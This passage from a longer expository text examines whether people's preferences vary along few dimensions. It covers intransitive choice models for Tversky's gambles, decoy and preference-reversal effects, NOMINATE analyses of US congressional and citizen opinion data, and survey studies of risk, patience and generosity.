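If every option has $y=1$, the expression in brackets is $x_A-x_B$ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. If we instead treat each option's two numbers as coordinates in a plane and place all the options on a circle of radius $r$ around the origin, the expression becomes $r^2$ times the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. This is positive when B is less than half a turn ahead of A, so each option tends to beat those in the half-circle ahead of it and lose to those behind.

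Rock, scissors and paper can be placed at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so that scissors are 120 degrees ahead of rock, paper is 120 degrees ahead of scissors, and rock is 120 degrees ahead of paper. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so with $r^2=2$, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, each 85 per cent of the time. If all the options lay within less than half a circle, the one furthest back would tend to beat all the others and there would be no cycles.

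Tversky's gambles fit on such a circle fairly well. The table below averages Participant 1's choices over pairs of gambles that are the same number of steps apart. The circle places each gamble 70 degrees from the next, with $r^2=1.5$. The last column comes from *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), which simplifies Tversky's additive difference model so that the log-odds of choosing the larger prize change by the same amount with every step.

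| Steps apart | Larger prize chosen, Participant 1 | Circle | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 32% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 19% | 20% |

Both models have two adjustable parameters for these gambles, and both reproduce the switch from choosing the larger prize to choosing the better chance of winning, which a Bradley–Terry scale cannot do. The straight-line model is the closer fit of the two.

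### One person, several rankings

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that even a reliable violation of weak stochastic transitivity need not mean that anyone has intransitive preferences. Their example is a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three places to meet. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices across days.

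The adviser's three rankings are the same as those of Ana, Ben and Chi, whose pooled choices between flats formed a cycle, but she is one person who holds them at different times. She also fits the ideal-point model exactly if the campus is the space and her classroom is an ideal point that moves.

Varying between consistent rankings cannot explain every set of choices. If someone ranks A above B with probability $p$ and B above C with probability $q$, the two must coincide at least $p+q-1$ of the time, and whenever they do, A is above C. This gives the triangle inequality:

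$$P(A,B)+P(B,C)-P(A,C)\le 1$$

The adviser's choices give $\tfrac23+\tfrac23-\tfrac13=1$, the largest value allowed. To satisfy the inequality, someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time must choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. If they chose A over C only 70 per cent of the time, their choices would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but consistent rankings could not explain them. For up to five options, consistent rankings can always explain choices that satisfy all the triangle inequalities.

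Participant 1's choices among a, c and e give $0.70+0.60-0.15=1.15$, which is too high. But with only twenty answers per pair, this could easily be chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together for each of Tversky's eight participants, they found a clear violation for only one. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets. Of the 54 tests, one per student and set, only two showed a significant violation, both for the same student. In simulations with choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the permitted region, the test detected the violation 77 per cent of the time, so it was not especially easy to pass.

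Tversky also compared his test statistics with the wrong distribution, as Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985. After correcting this, they found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity for only one of his participants. Ranyard and colleagues, using newer methods, raise the number to three.

The number of factors needed to explain a person's choices depends on which rankings the person varies between. Regenwetter and colleagues allow all 120 rankings of the five gambles, so their model alone is not evidence for few factors. A weighted sum of prize and chance would allow only two rankings, from a to e or from e to a, because the gambles are evenly spaced on both attributes. A person who moved between these two rankings would take the larger prize equally often in all ten pairs, but Participant 1's rate ranged from 15 to 85 per cent.

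Ideal points on a line allow more rankings, but they can't produce a cycle either. The middle of three options on a line is never ranked last, so whenever a person ranks one end above the middle, the other end comes last. If a person ranks one end above the middle more than half the time, they also rank it above the other end more than half the time, which rules out a cycle. Explaining a real cycle by a moving ideal point therefore requires at least two dimensions.

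### What the proportions hide

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objected that proportions cannot show whether each round of choices was consistent. A person might answer all three questions about A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In one case, the person uses three consistent rankings, in 33, 33 and 34 of the rounds. In the other, the person's choices are intransitive in every round, forming a cycle in one direction for 66 rounds and in the opposite direction for 34. The proportions are almost identical, and both cases satisfy the triangle inequality. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know which answers came from the same round, and the records of Tversky's experiment no longer show this.

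Regenwetter and colleagues also assume that a person's repeated choices are independent. Birnbaum checked this in their data and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, choices differed more between rounds that were further apart, which suggests that preferences drifted during the experiment. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi, Regenwetter and colleagues (2013) answered that Birnbaum's later tests of independence have unknown false-alarm rates and that the tests' results do not replicate within participants.

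Birnbaum nevertheless agrees that cycles are rare. In a study of 327 people using a version of Tversky's gambles, he and a colleague estimated that about 1 per cent had truly intransitive preferences among the three gambles they analysed. He also rejects the threshold rule. Anyone following it would ignore the chance of the higher amount when it was the same in both gambles, so changing it equally in both would not affect their choice. In the same study, about 95 per cent of people preferred a gamble with a 5 per cent chance of $4.25 and $3.25 otherwise to one with a 5 per cent chance of $7.25 and $1.25 otherwise. When the chance of the higher amount was 95 per cent in both gambles, only 7 per cent still preferred the first. Birnbaum (2010) reports other tests in which few individuals' choices fit any rule of this family.

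The most recent reanalysis, by Ranyard and colleagues, finds more cycles than this. It combines Tversky's data with four replications, 116 people in all, and fits the straight-line model alongside a version of the threshold rule. One or both models, with settings that violate weak stochastic transitivity, best described 34 people by one statistical method and 41 by another. With settings that violate the triangle inequality, the counts were 18 and 27. These counts treat the 26 people whom Tversky and a later researcher screened out as showing no cycles, because no full record of their choices exists. The straight-line model usually fit better than the threshold rule, which suggests that most of these people weighed prize against chance and did not simply ignore small differences.

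So a substantial minority of people probably do choose in cycles when the gambles are designed to produce them, but most do not. The dispute has little effect on the within-person claim, because the models that fit the cycles use two attributes and many of the people without cycles seem to use only one. In an earlier review of six replications, *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor report that many transitive patterns match a rule of choosing the gamble that is best on a single attribute.

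### Similar options and the celebrity data

Choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the strong form. Carroll and De Soete (1991), in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, illustrate this with holidays. Someone who is indifferent between Hawaii and Acapulco will always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Hawaii alone. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires that the same person always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Acapulco. This is absurd, because a dollar hardly matters in a choice between two very different places.

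Their remedy is to let the weights in a weighted sum vary. On each occasion the person draws a fresh set of weights from normal curves around fixed averages. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently, the chance of choosing A over B is

$$P(A,B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A-u_B}{d_{AB}}\right)$$

where $u$ is an option's average utility, $d_{AB}$ is the distance between the two options in the space of factors, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Utility is on top and dissimilarity underneath, so a small advantage decides the matter between similar options and counts for little between dissimilar ones.

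Suppose that Acapulco and Hawaii lie 10 units apart on a holiday-type factor with an average weight of 0, and that an extra dollar adds 0.1 on a money factor with an average weight of 3. Hawaii plus a dollar then has a utility advantage of 0.3 over both plain Hawaii and Acapulco. Its distance from plain Hawaii is 0.1, so the ratio of advantage to distance is 3 and the chance of choosing it is 99.9 per cent. Its distance from Acapulco is just over 10, so the ratio is 0.03 and the chance is 51 per cent. Two factors are therefore enough to let the dollar nearly decide the choice between the two Hawaii trips without much affecting the choice between Hawaii and Acapulco.

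Carroll and De Soete tested models of this kind on data from a 1971 experiment by David Rumelhart and James Greeno, who asked 234 undergraduates which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for 15 minutes. The nine celebrities were three politicians (Charles de Gaulle, Lyndon Johnson and Harold Wilson), three film stars (Brigitte Bardot, Sophia Loren and Elizabeth Taylor) and three athletes (A. J. Foyt, Johnny Unitas and Carl Yastrzemski). Rumelhart and Greeno had found that the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity, so Thurstone's Case V fitted them badly.

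A two-dimensional model with a varying ideal point fitted best. One dimension separated politicians from entertainers, and the other separated film stars from athletes. All the film stars were women and all the athletes were men, so the second dimension could equally reflect gender. The average ideal point was nearest to Johnson.

Carroll and De Soete find it remarkable that a single table of pooled choices shows both how similar and how popular the options are. For the pooled choices, one number per celebrity is too few and two are about right. The result is weaker evidence about any individual student, because the model treats all 234 as repetitions of one person. An ideal point that seems to move may just reflect differences between students whose own tastes are fixed.

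With normally distributed weights, if $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$ are both at least one half, the model also requires $P(A,C)$ to be at least as large as the smaller of the two. Carroll and De Soete call this condition moderate stochastic transitivity. It rules out the cycles at issue in Tversky's gambles.

### Decoys

People's choices can also depend on which other options are on the menu. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto offered people two products, each better than the other on one attribute. They then added a decoy that was worse than one of the products, the target, but not clearly worse than its competitor. Hardly anyone chose the decoy, but adding it increased the share of people who chose the target.

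This challenges fixed utilities more deeply than a cycle does. Someone who picks the target from three products must rank it above both others, and so would also have picked it from the original two. Adding a product therefore cannot raise the target's share unless the rankings themselves change, however much a person varies between rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues' explanation of Tversky's cycles thus does not work for decoys.

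Adding an option can change people's choices by shifting the weights they give to attributes. In an invented example, two beers are scored for quality and cheapness. The target scores 6 and 4 and the competitor scores 4 and 6, so with equal weights both total 10. A decoy is then added that scores 5 and 4, making it worse than the target on quality and equal on cheapness. If seeing the decoy draws attention to quality and raises the weight on quality from 1 to 1.2, the target scores 11.2 and the competitor 10.8. The choices still depend on only two attributes, but no fixed pair of weights describes them both with and without the decoy.

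This may not happen often outside the laboratory. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), argued that the effect depends on describing every attribute with a number. When they showed products in pictures, or let people experience an attribute directly, the effect generally disappeared. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is inferior and to have no strong preference already, and that many realistic choices do not meet these conditions. Both sides therefore accept that decoys work only under some conditions. Decoys are probably a minor problem for a model with fixed weights when people choose between films or faces, which nobody experiences as a list of numbers.

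### Choosing and pricing

A different kind of inconsistency appears when researchers change the question. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used pairs of gambles in which one offered a high chance of a modest prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, so it was not limited to students.

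If choices and prices both came from one utility, people would set a higher price on the gamble they chose, apart from errors. Random errors would produce reversals in both directions, but the reversals were mostly in one direction. A common explanation is that setting a price in dollars makes people think more about the prize, which is also in dollars.

Two attributes can also reproduce this. In an invented example, the safer gamble scores 9 for chance and 2 for prize, and the riskier one scores 3 and 7. If people give chance a weight of 2 and prize a weight of 1 when choosing, the safer gamble wins by 20 to 13. If they reverse the weights when setting a price, the riskier gamble wins by 17 to 13.

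### Are there preferences to measure?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic drew a more radical conclusion from such results, arguing that people often have no preference until someone asks for one. They then construct it, in a way that depends on the wording, the options offered and the kind of answer required. On this view, a utility estimated from pairwise choices describes how a person answers pairwise questions, and it may not predict what the same person would pay. Preferences about chatbot answers can also flip from one dataset to another.

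People may still construct their preferences from only a few attributes. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic himself proposed that the weights on attributes depend on the task, and that the more important attribute gets more weight when people choose between options than when they match one option to another. According to Ranyard and colleagues, Tversky saw his threshold rule as consistent with this later evidence that people rely on the most prominent attribute. In the examples of the beers and the priced gambles, too, the same two attributes are present throughout and their weights change.

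This reply saves the within-person claim but may leave it with little content. If the weights can take any value in any setting, two attributes can explain almost any choice after the fact. The claim then has content only if we can say in advance how a person will weigh the attributes, or at least use the weights from one setting to predict choices in another.

Ranyard and colleagues provide a small test of this with Tversky's gambles, using people's choices in one condition to predict who would choose in cycles in another. In one replication, they based the predictions on choices made under time pressure. Of the 10 people they expected to choose in cycles, 7 or 8 did so without time pressure, depending on the statistical method, compared with only 2 or 3 of the other 19. In another replication, they based the predictions on slightly different gambles, adjusted so that all five had the same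 expected value. Only 2 of the 6 people they expected to choose in cycles did so, compared with 2 of the other 12. The way these people combined two attributes was fairly stable with and without time pressure, but it carried over poorly to a new set of gambles.

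## Votes in the US Congress: one or two dimensions

The studies of nationalities and gambles mostly tested whether one scale fits a group's pooled choices or one person's repeated choices. The voting record of the US Congress is a better test of the between-person claim, that people's preferences differ along few axes, because hundreds of members answered the same long list of questions. In a roll-call vote, the clerk records each member's Yea or Nay. Each vote is a pairwise choice between a proposal and the status quo, meaning whatever will happen if the proposal fails.

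### How NOMINATE places legislators

The standard method for analysing these votes is NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It builds on Coombs' ideal-point model. In *The Evolving Influence of Psychometrics in Political Science*, Poole credits Duncan MacRae with proposing the same model of voting in the 1950s, when computers were too slow to fit it.

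Each legislator has an ideal point, and each roll call has two points of its own, one for the outcome if the proposal passes and one for the outcome if it fails. Legislators usually vote for the nearer outcome. If $d_Y$ and $d_N$ are a legislator's distances from the Yea and Nay outcomes, the chance of a Yea is

$$P(\text{Yea})=\Phi\!\left(\beta\left[e^{-d_Y^2/2}-e^{-d_N^2/2}\right]\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and a larger $\beta$ means fewer votes for the more distant outcome. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, give the example of a legislator who wants to spend $300 billion on defence. Offered $299 billion or $301 billion, this legislator might vote either way, but would rarely choose $200 billion over $300 billion.

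The fitting procedure has to infer all these points from the votes. It starts with a rough guess at the legislators' positions, finds the outcome points that best match the votes, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats.

Suppose a bill is at −0.3 on a left–right line and the status quo is at 0.5. The cutting point is halfway between the two, at 0.1. The model predicts that legislators to the left of the cutting point will vote Yea and those to the right will vote Nay.

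| Legislator | Position | Predicted vote | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | −0.9 | Yea | Nay |
| Baker | −0.5 | Yea | Yea |
| Cruz | 0.0 | Yea | Yea |
| Diaz | 0.3 | Nay | Nay |
| Evans | 0.8 | Nay | Nay |

The model classifies four of the five votes correctly. No cutting point does better, and only those between Cruz and Diaz do as well. The positions of the two outcomes are much less certain, since a bill at −0.6 and a status quo at 0.8 would have the same midpoint and predict the same votes.

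Adams, the furthest left, may have voted Nay because the bill did not go far enough. With $\beta$ at 7.8, about the value for Congress as a whole, the formula gives this vote a probability of roughly one in 6,000. If Adams were at 0, the probability would be 28 per cent. A few such votes can therefore pull a legislator's estimated position towards the centre. *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*, from UChicago News, reports that Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis estimated that protest votes by members of the majority party make up only 1 to 3 per cent of House votes. Yet standard methods ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and five other progressive Democrats between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. When Fowler and Lewis allowed for protest votes, all six were among the seven most liberal members.

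Ideal-point and weighted-sum models need the same number of dimensions for roll-call votes, although they can need different numbers for rankings. With squared distances, the ideal-point model is a weighted sum with one extra factor that has the same weight for everybody. In a vote between two outcomes, that factor only adds a constant for the roll call. NOMINATE's bell-shaped utilities change the vote probabilities but don't move the dividing line between Yea and Nay.

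### How well one and two dimensions fit

Many roll calls are lopsided, so a high share of correct classifications may mean little. If 95 of 100 senators vote Yea, guessing Yea for everyone is 95 per cent accurate. Researchers therefore also report the aggregate proportional reduction in error, or APRE:

$$\text{APRE}=\frac{\text{votes on the losing or smaller side}-\text{classification errors}}{\text{votes on the losing or smaller side}}$$

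with both quantities added up over all roll calls. Guessing the majority side every time scores 0, and perfect classification scores 1. In the example, two legislators are in the minority and the model makes one error, so the score is 0.5.

Voteview, the project that publishes NOMINATE scores, reports how well the scores fit votes in all Congresses from 1789 to 2014. Two dimensions correctly classify 87.2 per cent of about 17 million individual votes, with an aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) of 0.62 (Royce Carroll, Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues, 2015, *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*). These figures imply that guessing the majority side on each vote would have been right about 66 per cent of the time.

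This analysis assigned each member one position for an entire career. Separate analyses of the two chambers, which allowed members' positions to change steadily, correctly classified 87.8 per cent of House votes and 86.1 per cent of Senate votes. Weighted by the number of votes, their combined accuracy is only about a quarter of a percentage point higher than with fixed positions, so most members' positions relative to their colleagues must be fairly stable.

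Most of the model's accuracy comes from the first dimension, especially now. A gap on the second dimension adds only about a sixth as much to the squared distance as an equal gap on the first. Voteview's *The Polarization of the Congressional Parties* (2016) reports that a single dimension accounts for about 93 per cent of choices in the Congress that began in 2015. For the years just before, Carroll and colleagues report an APRE of about 0.85 with two dimensions and average majorities of 65 to 70 per cent, which together imply that about 95 per cent of votes were classified correctly. The second dimension therefore adds perhaps two percentage points of accuracy today.

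The second dimension has mattered more in some periods than in others. Voteview interprets the first dimension as conflict over the government's role in the economy. It interprets the second as regional conflict, first over slavery, then over whether silver should back the currency alongside gold, and after 1937 over civil rights. The second dimension faded after the civil rights laws of the 1960s.

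One dimension was not enough to describe voting in the mid-twentieth century. Republicans opposed both wings of the Democratic Party on ordinary party votes, southern Democrats opposed the other two blocs on civil rights, and northern Democrats opposed the other two on some labour bills. A single line can represent any two of these splits but not all three, because the bloc in the middle can't vote alone against both ends. Just before the Civil War, even two dimensions were not enough. According to Everson and colleagues, Poole and Rosenthal found so many dimensions in that period that they called Congress "chaotic".

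These figures describe the same votes that the researchers used to fit the model. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, ran a stricter test on the Senate of 2005–2007. They hid a random tenth of the individual votes, fitted models with up to 25 dimensions to the rest, and predicted the hidden votes. The one-dimensional model predicted nearly 90 per cent of them correctly, about 20 percentage points more than a model without ideal points. Adding more dimensions did not significantly improve accuracy, and beyond three dimensions accuracy fell.

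### Parties and the agenda

A model can predict votes well without accurately describing what legislators want. Suppose legislators disagree in ten unrelated ways, but the majority party's leaders schedule only bills that unite their party against the other. Every recorded vote then splits along party lines, and one dimension is enough to classify all the votes correctly. Leaders can have a similar effect by pressing reluctant members to vote with the party.

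Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) show in *Polarization and Ideology* that this result does not require party pressure or control of the agenda. They simulated legislatures of 101 members in two parties, with between 1 and 20 unrelated issue dimensions. Members voted on randomly generated proposals according to their own ideal points, with some error. The researchers then applied a version of NOMINATE to 525 votes from each legislature.

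When the parties had the same average views, the results resembled those of the real Senate only if the legislature had one to three true dimensions. When the party averages were three standard deviations apart on a few issues, even legislatures with 15 true dimensions typically gave results within the real Senate's range since 1945. In the Senate of 1959–1960, perhaps the least polarised since the war, the gap was about three or four standard deviations.

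We can see why from the variances. Suppose there are 15 unrelated issues, the variance within each party is 1 on every issue, and the averages of two equally large parties are 3 units apart on four of the issues. The distance between the party averages is $\sqrt{4\times3^2}=6$, so each lies 3 from the middle. The variance along the line joining them is $3^2+1=10$, and in each of the other 14 directions it is 1. The party line therefore accounts for $10/24$, or 42 per cent, of the total variance, and each of the other directions accounts for about 4 per cent. Someone who counts factors by looking for a steep drop in variance followed by a gentle slope would count one.

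To get round this, Aldrich and colleagues analysed each party separately. In their simulations, this indicated the true number of dimensions well, however far apart the parties were. In the real Senate, one dimension fitted the votes of all senators increasingly well after the 1960s, but its fit within each party stayed about the same. They concluded that the parties had moved apart while disagreement stayed about as complex as before.

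That conclusion depends on what causes disagreement within a party. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that the method could give misleading results if votes that divide a party reach the floor only under particular conditions, or if members depart from the party line mostly at random. They consider the second possibility unlikely because members hold consistent positions even within their parties. The simulations also keep the spread of views within each party fixed. If real parties became more uniform as they moved apart, the remaining disagreements would be harder to predict, and a single dimension would fit them less well even if no other dimension existed.

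McCarty's *In Defense of DW-NOMINATE* (2016) accepts many objections to NOMINATE as valid but calls their practical implications "often overstated". It argues that correct use of the scores or closely related measures can deal with almost all the objections. Everson and colleagues add that scores from rival statistical methods correlate closely with NOMINATE's, so low dimensionality cannot be dismissed. This agreement is a good answer to doubts about the statistics, but the methods would also agree if the votes misrepresented members' views.

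The two sides mainly dispute whether the first dimension measures ideology or simply whatever divides the parties. Aldrich and colleagues accept that one or two dimensions predict a great deal of legislative behaviour. The distinction matters most when party divisions don't match ideological ones, as in the 1920s. According to Caughey and Schickler (2016), party lines in that decade matched the main ideological debates poorly, and NOMINATE scores are hard to interpret. Today the parties divide on most votes. Saunders reports in *Watch Congress Evolve in Two and a Half Minutes* that a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other in 85.3 per cent of roll calls in 2025, the highest share since the publisher Congressional Quarterly began counting in 1953.

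### Ordinary citizens

Citizens have no party leaders to answer to, and their opinions are much less predictable than votes in Congress. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse used the word "constraint" for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. He found only weak correlations between Americans' opinions on different issues, and many people's answers to the same question changed from one interview to the next, seemingly at random.

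Weak correlations could mean that people have no real opinions, or that they have real opinions that don't follow a common pattern. To separate these, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, reanalysed a survey by David Broockman. It asked 1,137 Americans 13 policy questions in January 2014, and 513 of them answered again in late February. The model treats person $i$'s answer to question $j$ at time $t$ as the sum of three parts:

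$$y_{ijt}=b_j\theta_i+\nu_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The first part is ideology, the person's position $\theta_i$ on a dimension common to all the questions. The second is idiosyncrasy, a stable opinion on one question that the person's other answers do not predict. The third is instability, the part that differs between the two interviews.

On average, ideology accounted for 14 per cent of the variation, idiosyncrasy for 42 per cent and instability for 45 per cent (the figures are rounded). On the model's underlying scale, answers to the same question about seven weeks apart therefore correlate at about 0.55, while answers to two different questions correlate at only about 0.14. Some of the instability may reflect real changes of mind, which the survey cannot distinguish from careless answers. People's views on immigration and marijuana were fairly stable but hardly predictable from their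 other opinions. Their answers about unions were both unstable and unpredictable.

Even among stable opinions, the common dimension explains only about a quarter of the differences between people. Explaining the rest would take a separate dimension for nearly every question, so a few dimensions describe the differences between these citizens badly. Ideology explained 23 per cent of the variation in the half of the sample that knew more about politics, 12 per cent in the other half, and 55 per cent among state legislators who answered many of the same questions.

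Researchers disagree about whether citizens share a second dimension. In Lauderdale and colleagues' analysis, adding one raised the ideological share from 14 to 24 per cent. Marble and Tyler used 28 questions from a large 2012 election survey and found that a second dimension did not improve predictions of hidden answers. Both could be right if the second dimension exists but is too weak to estimate well from a few dozen answers per person. Marble and Tyler also warn that weak constraint is not evidence of many shared dimensions, because people can share a single dimension and still decide most issues for their own reasons.

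### Centrists and people with mixed views

A score near the middle of the scale can describe a centrist, who wants to keep taxes, abortion law, gun laws and environmental rules roughly as they are. It can also describe someone who wants much higher taxes on the rich, a ban on most abortions, far stricter gun control and much looser environmental rules, because these liberal and conservative positions may average out to the same score.

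Broockman argued that many apparent moderates hold strong views on particular issues, which their average scores hide. The large idiosyncratic share in his survey is consistent with this. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on repeated interviews with British voters, also finds that idiosyncratic opinions are widespread and that they significantly affect people's political choices.

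Fowler and five colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Moderates* (2023). They divided people who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers into those with centrist views, those whose answers seem random, and those with real views that a single dimension describes poorly. They estimated that a large proportion were centrists on the same dimension that separates liberals from conservatives. The results depend partly on how the questions are asked. Someone with middling views will support a mild liberal proposal and a mild conservative one, and a yes-or-no survey may record this as a mixture of opposing views. Broockman's questions offered a range of positions, which makes strong views easier to see but also gives people more ways to answer inconsistently. When Lauderdale and colleagues reduced his scales to three options, the ideological share rose from 14 to 20 per cent, and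 the share due to instability fell by the same amount.

### What institutions contribute

If agenda control and party pressure explained the whole gap between politicians and citizens, the gap would shrink when both groups answer surveys, or when citizens consider the bills that Congress voted on. Marble and Tyler made both comparisons, again by predicting answers they had hidden from the model.

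| People and questions | Correct with one dimension | Gain over a model without ideal points |
|---|---|---|
| US senators, roll calls | nearly 90% | about 20 points |
| State legislators, policy survey | about 83% | over 20 points |
| Public, policy survey | about 69% | about 7 points |
| Public, bills voted on in Congress | about 71% | about 8 points |

State legislators were about as predictable in a survey as senators were in roll calls, although no leader chose the questions or tracked their answers. Citizens were hard to predict even when asked about bills from Congress. One survey of political candidates fits this pattern less well. A one-dimensional model correctly predicted only about 75 per cent of their answers, less than 10 percentage points more than the model without ideal points, and a second dimension added about 2 points. However, nearly four fifths of the answers in that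 data set were missing.

Politicians' answers can therefore look one-dimensional even without pressure and scheduling within a legislature. But the legislators in the survey belonged to two polarised parties, so the argument of Aldrich and colleagues applies to them too. Parties may also shape politicians' opinions long before any vote, by attracting people who already agree with them and by teaching members which positions go together.

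Legislatures without strong parties offer more direct evidence. Aldrich and colleagues cite Jeffery Jenkins's research on one of them, the Confederate Congress of the 1860s, whose votes lacked the stable, low-dimensional structure found in the US Congress. Other researchers found similar results in state legislatures without strong two-party systems. These legislatures differed from Congress in other ways, and the Confederacy was fighting a war, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of parties. It does suggest that without parties, more dimensions would be needed to describe how legislators vote.

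Votes on abortion did not originally follow the first dimension of congressional voting, but came to do so as Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides. A member's votes on taxes now predict their votes on abortion, although neither position logically requires the other.

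## Choices about money, risk and delay: how many traits lie behind them

Members of Congress can learn from their parties which positions go together, but no party tells people that someone who refuses a gamble should also be patient or generous. Choices about money therefore test the between-person claim without that influence. Economists usually pay participants according to what they choose, because they think people answer more truthfully when something is at stake.

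### From a list of choices to a number

Suppose someone can choose between a sure amount and a ticket that pays 5,000 points half the time and nothing otherwise. A single choice shows only which one they prefer. To find out how much the ticket is worth to them, economists use a multiple price list, a column of choices in which the ticket stays the same and the sure amount rises. *Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) used this ticket, with 1,000 points worth about a dollar. The rows below are only an illustration.

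| Sure amount | Choice |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ticket |
| 1,500 | ticket |
| 2,000 | ticket |
| 2,500 | sure amount |
| 3,000 | sure amount |

The switch means that this person values the ticket at between 2,000 and 2,500 points, say 2,250. This value is called the ticket's certainty equivalent. The ticket pays 2,500 on average, so the person would give up a tenth of its expected value to avoid the risk and gets a risk-aversion score of 0.10. Someone who switches only above 2,500 likes the risk and gets a negative score.

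The list for patience offers a choice between 4,000 points in 45 days and a smaller amount now. Someone who switches at 3,200 values a delayed point at 0.8 of an immediate one, or about 0.86 for a delay of one month. The average monthly figure in the *Econographics* sample was 0.87. Lists can also measure how people feel about inequality. One option gives the participant and a stranger 4,000 points each, and the other gives the stranger 6,500 and the participant an amount that changes from row to row. A participant who accepts 3,500 in the uneven split gives up 500 points to make the stranger better off. The usual measure of altruism is simpler and doesn't use pairwise choices. Participants divide 6,000 points between themselves and a stranger. On average they gave away 41 per cent.

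The price lists hide some inconsistency because the software allowed only one switch per list. Nobody could choose 2,000 points over the ticket and then choose the ticket over 2,500 points. The method also assumes that a price measures the same thing as a choice, but preference reversals give reason to doubt this.

### Six components from 21 measures

Chapman and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in spring 2016. The survey took 45 minutes to an hour, and participants earned about $9 on average, based on two randomly selected questions. From the answers, the researchers calculated 21 measures: eight of social preferences, nine of attitudes to risk and uncertainty, three of overconfidence and one of patience. They looked for components, which are weighted sums of the measures that capture as much of the variation between people as possible. They kept a component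 only if its eigenvalue was larger than the average from random data with the same number of people and measures. Six components met this test and together accounted for 60 per cent of the variation.

| Component | What it mainly combines | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | giving to a stranger, trusting one, and returning money to one | 14% |
| Risk aversion: WTA | the price at which people sell a lottery ticket, and the sure amounts they accept instead of lotteries | 13% |
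| Inequality aversion/WTP | the price people pay for a ticket, the prize they need before taking a risk, and dislike of unequal splits | 11% |
| Overconfidence | overrating one's score, one's rank and the precision of one's knowledge | 8% |
| Impulsivity | paying to punish strangers, and impatience | 8% |
| Uncertainty | dislike of unknown odds and of lotteries with two stages | 7% |

In the simplest economic theory, the curvature of a person's utility for money determines all their choices between lotteries. That would produce one risk component, but Chapman and colleagues found two that were nearly unrelated. People priced the same lottery tickets as sellers (willingness to accept, or WTA) and as buyers (willingness to pay, or WTP), and the two prices correlated at −0.11. The selling price was closely related to risk aversion on lists like the one above, with a correlation of −0.66.

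The impulsivity component is also unexpected. Participants read about a stranger who gave all their points to a second stranger, who returned nothing. Participants could then pay to take points away from either stranger. About two thirds punished the one who returned nothing. One third punished the one who gave the points away, and almost all of them punished both. So the component is hard to read as a concern for fairness.

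The number of components, six, is less certain than the groupings. A common rule of thumb, which is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, gives eight. With eight, generosity splits into returning money and a combination of giving and trusting, and overconfidence splits too. The number also depends on what the survey measures. Patience has no component of its own, but the survey included only one measure of it, so it could hardly have formed one. The six components leave 65 per cent of the variation in patience unexplained. Chapman and colleagues had no room for competitiveness or for tasks that involve real effort, and say that more measures might produce either broader clusters or more dimensions.

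Chapman and colleagues calculated the 60 per cent from correlations they had already corrected for measurement error. Where they measured something twice, the two results correlated at 0.66 on average, so the six components probably explain only about 40 per cent of the variation in single answers.

People can differ along a few components without falling into a few types. When Chapman and colleagues used algorithms to sort people into groups, a single group fit best, with no gaps separating people into types. They also split each measure at its median, which gives about two million possible combinations of high and low scores, and found that 1,000 people filled 979 of them. The eight social measures alone give 256 combinations, and people filled 133. About 251 would be filled if the eight measures were unrelated and split evenly. Some of the shortfall must come from uneven splits, since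 many people gave identical answers, but much of it probably reflects correlations among the measures.

### Questionnaires agree, choice tasks mostly do not

Psychologists have more often measured attitudes to risk by asking about them. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches in 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, who spent a day at a study centre in Basel or Berlin. The 39 measures came from questionnaires ("Are you generally a risk-taking person?"), reports of activities such as smoking and gambling, and tasks, most of which used real money. In one task, participants pump up a simulated balloon, and each pump either earns them more money or bursts the balloon. After six months, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

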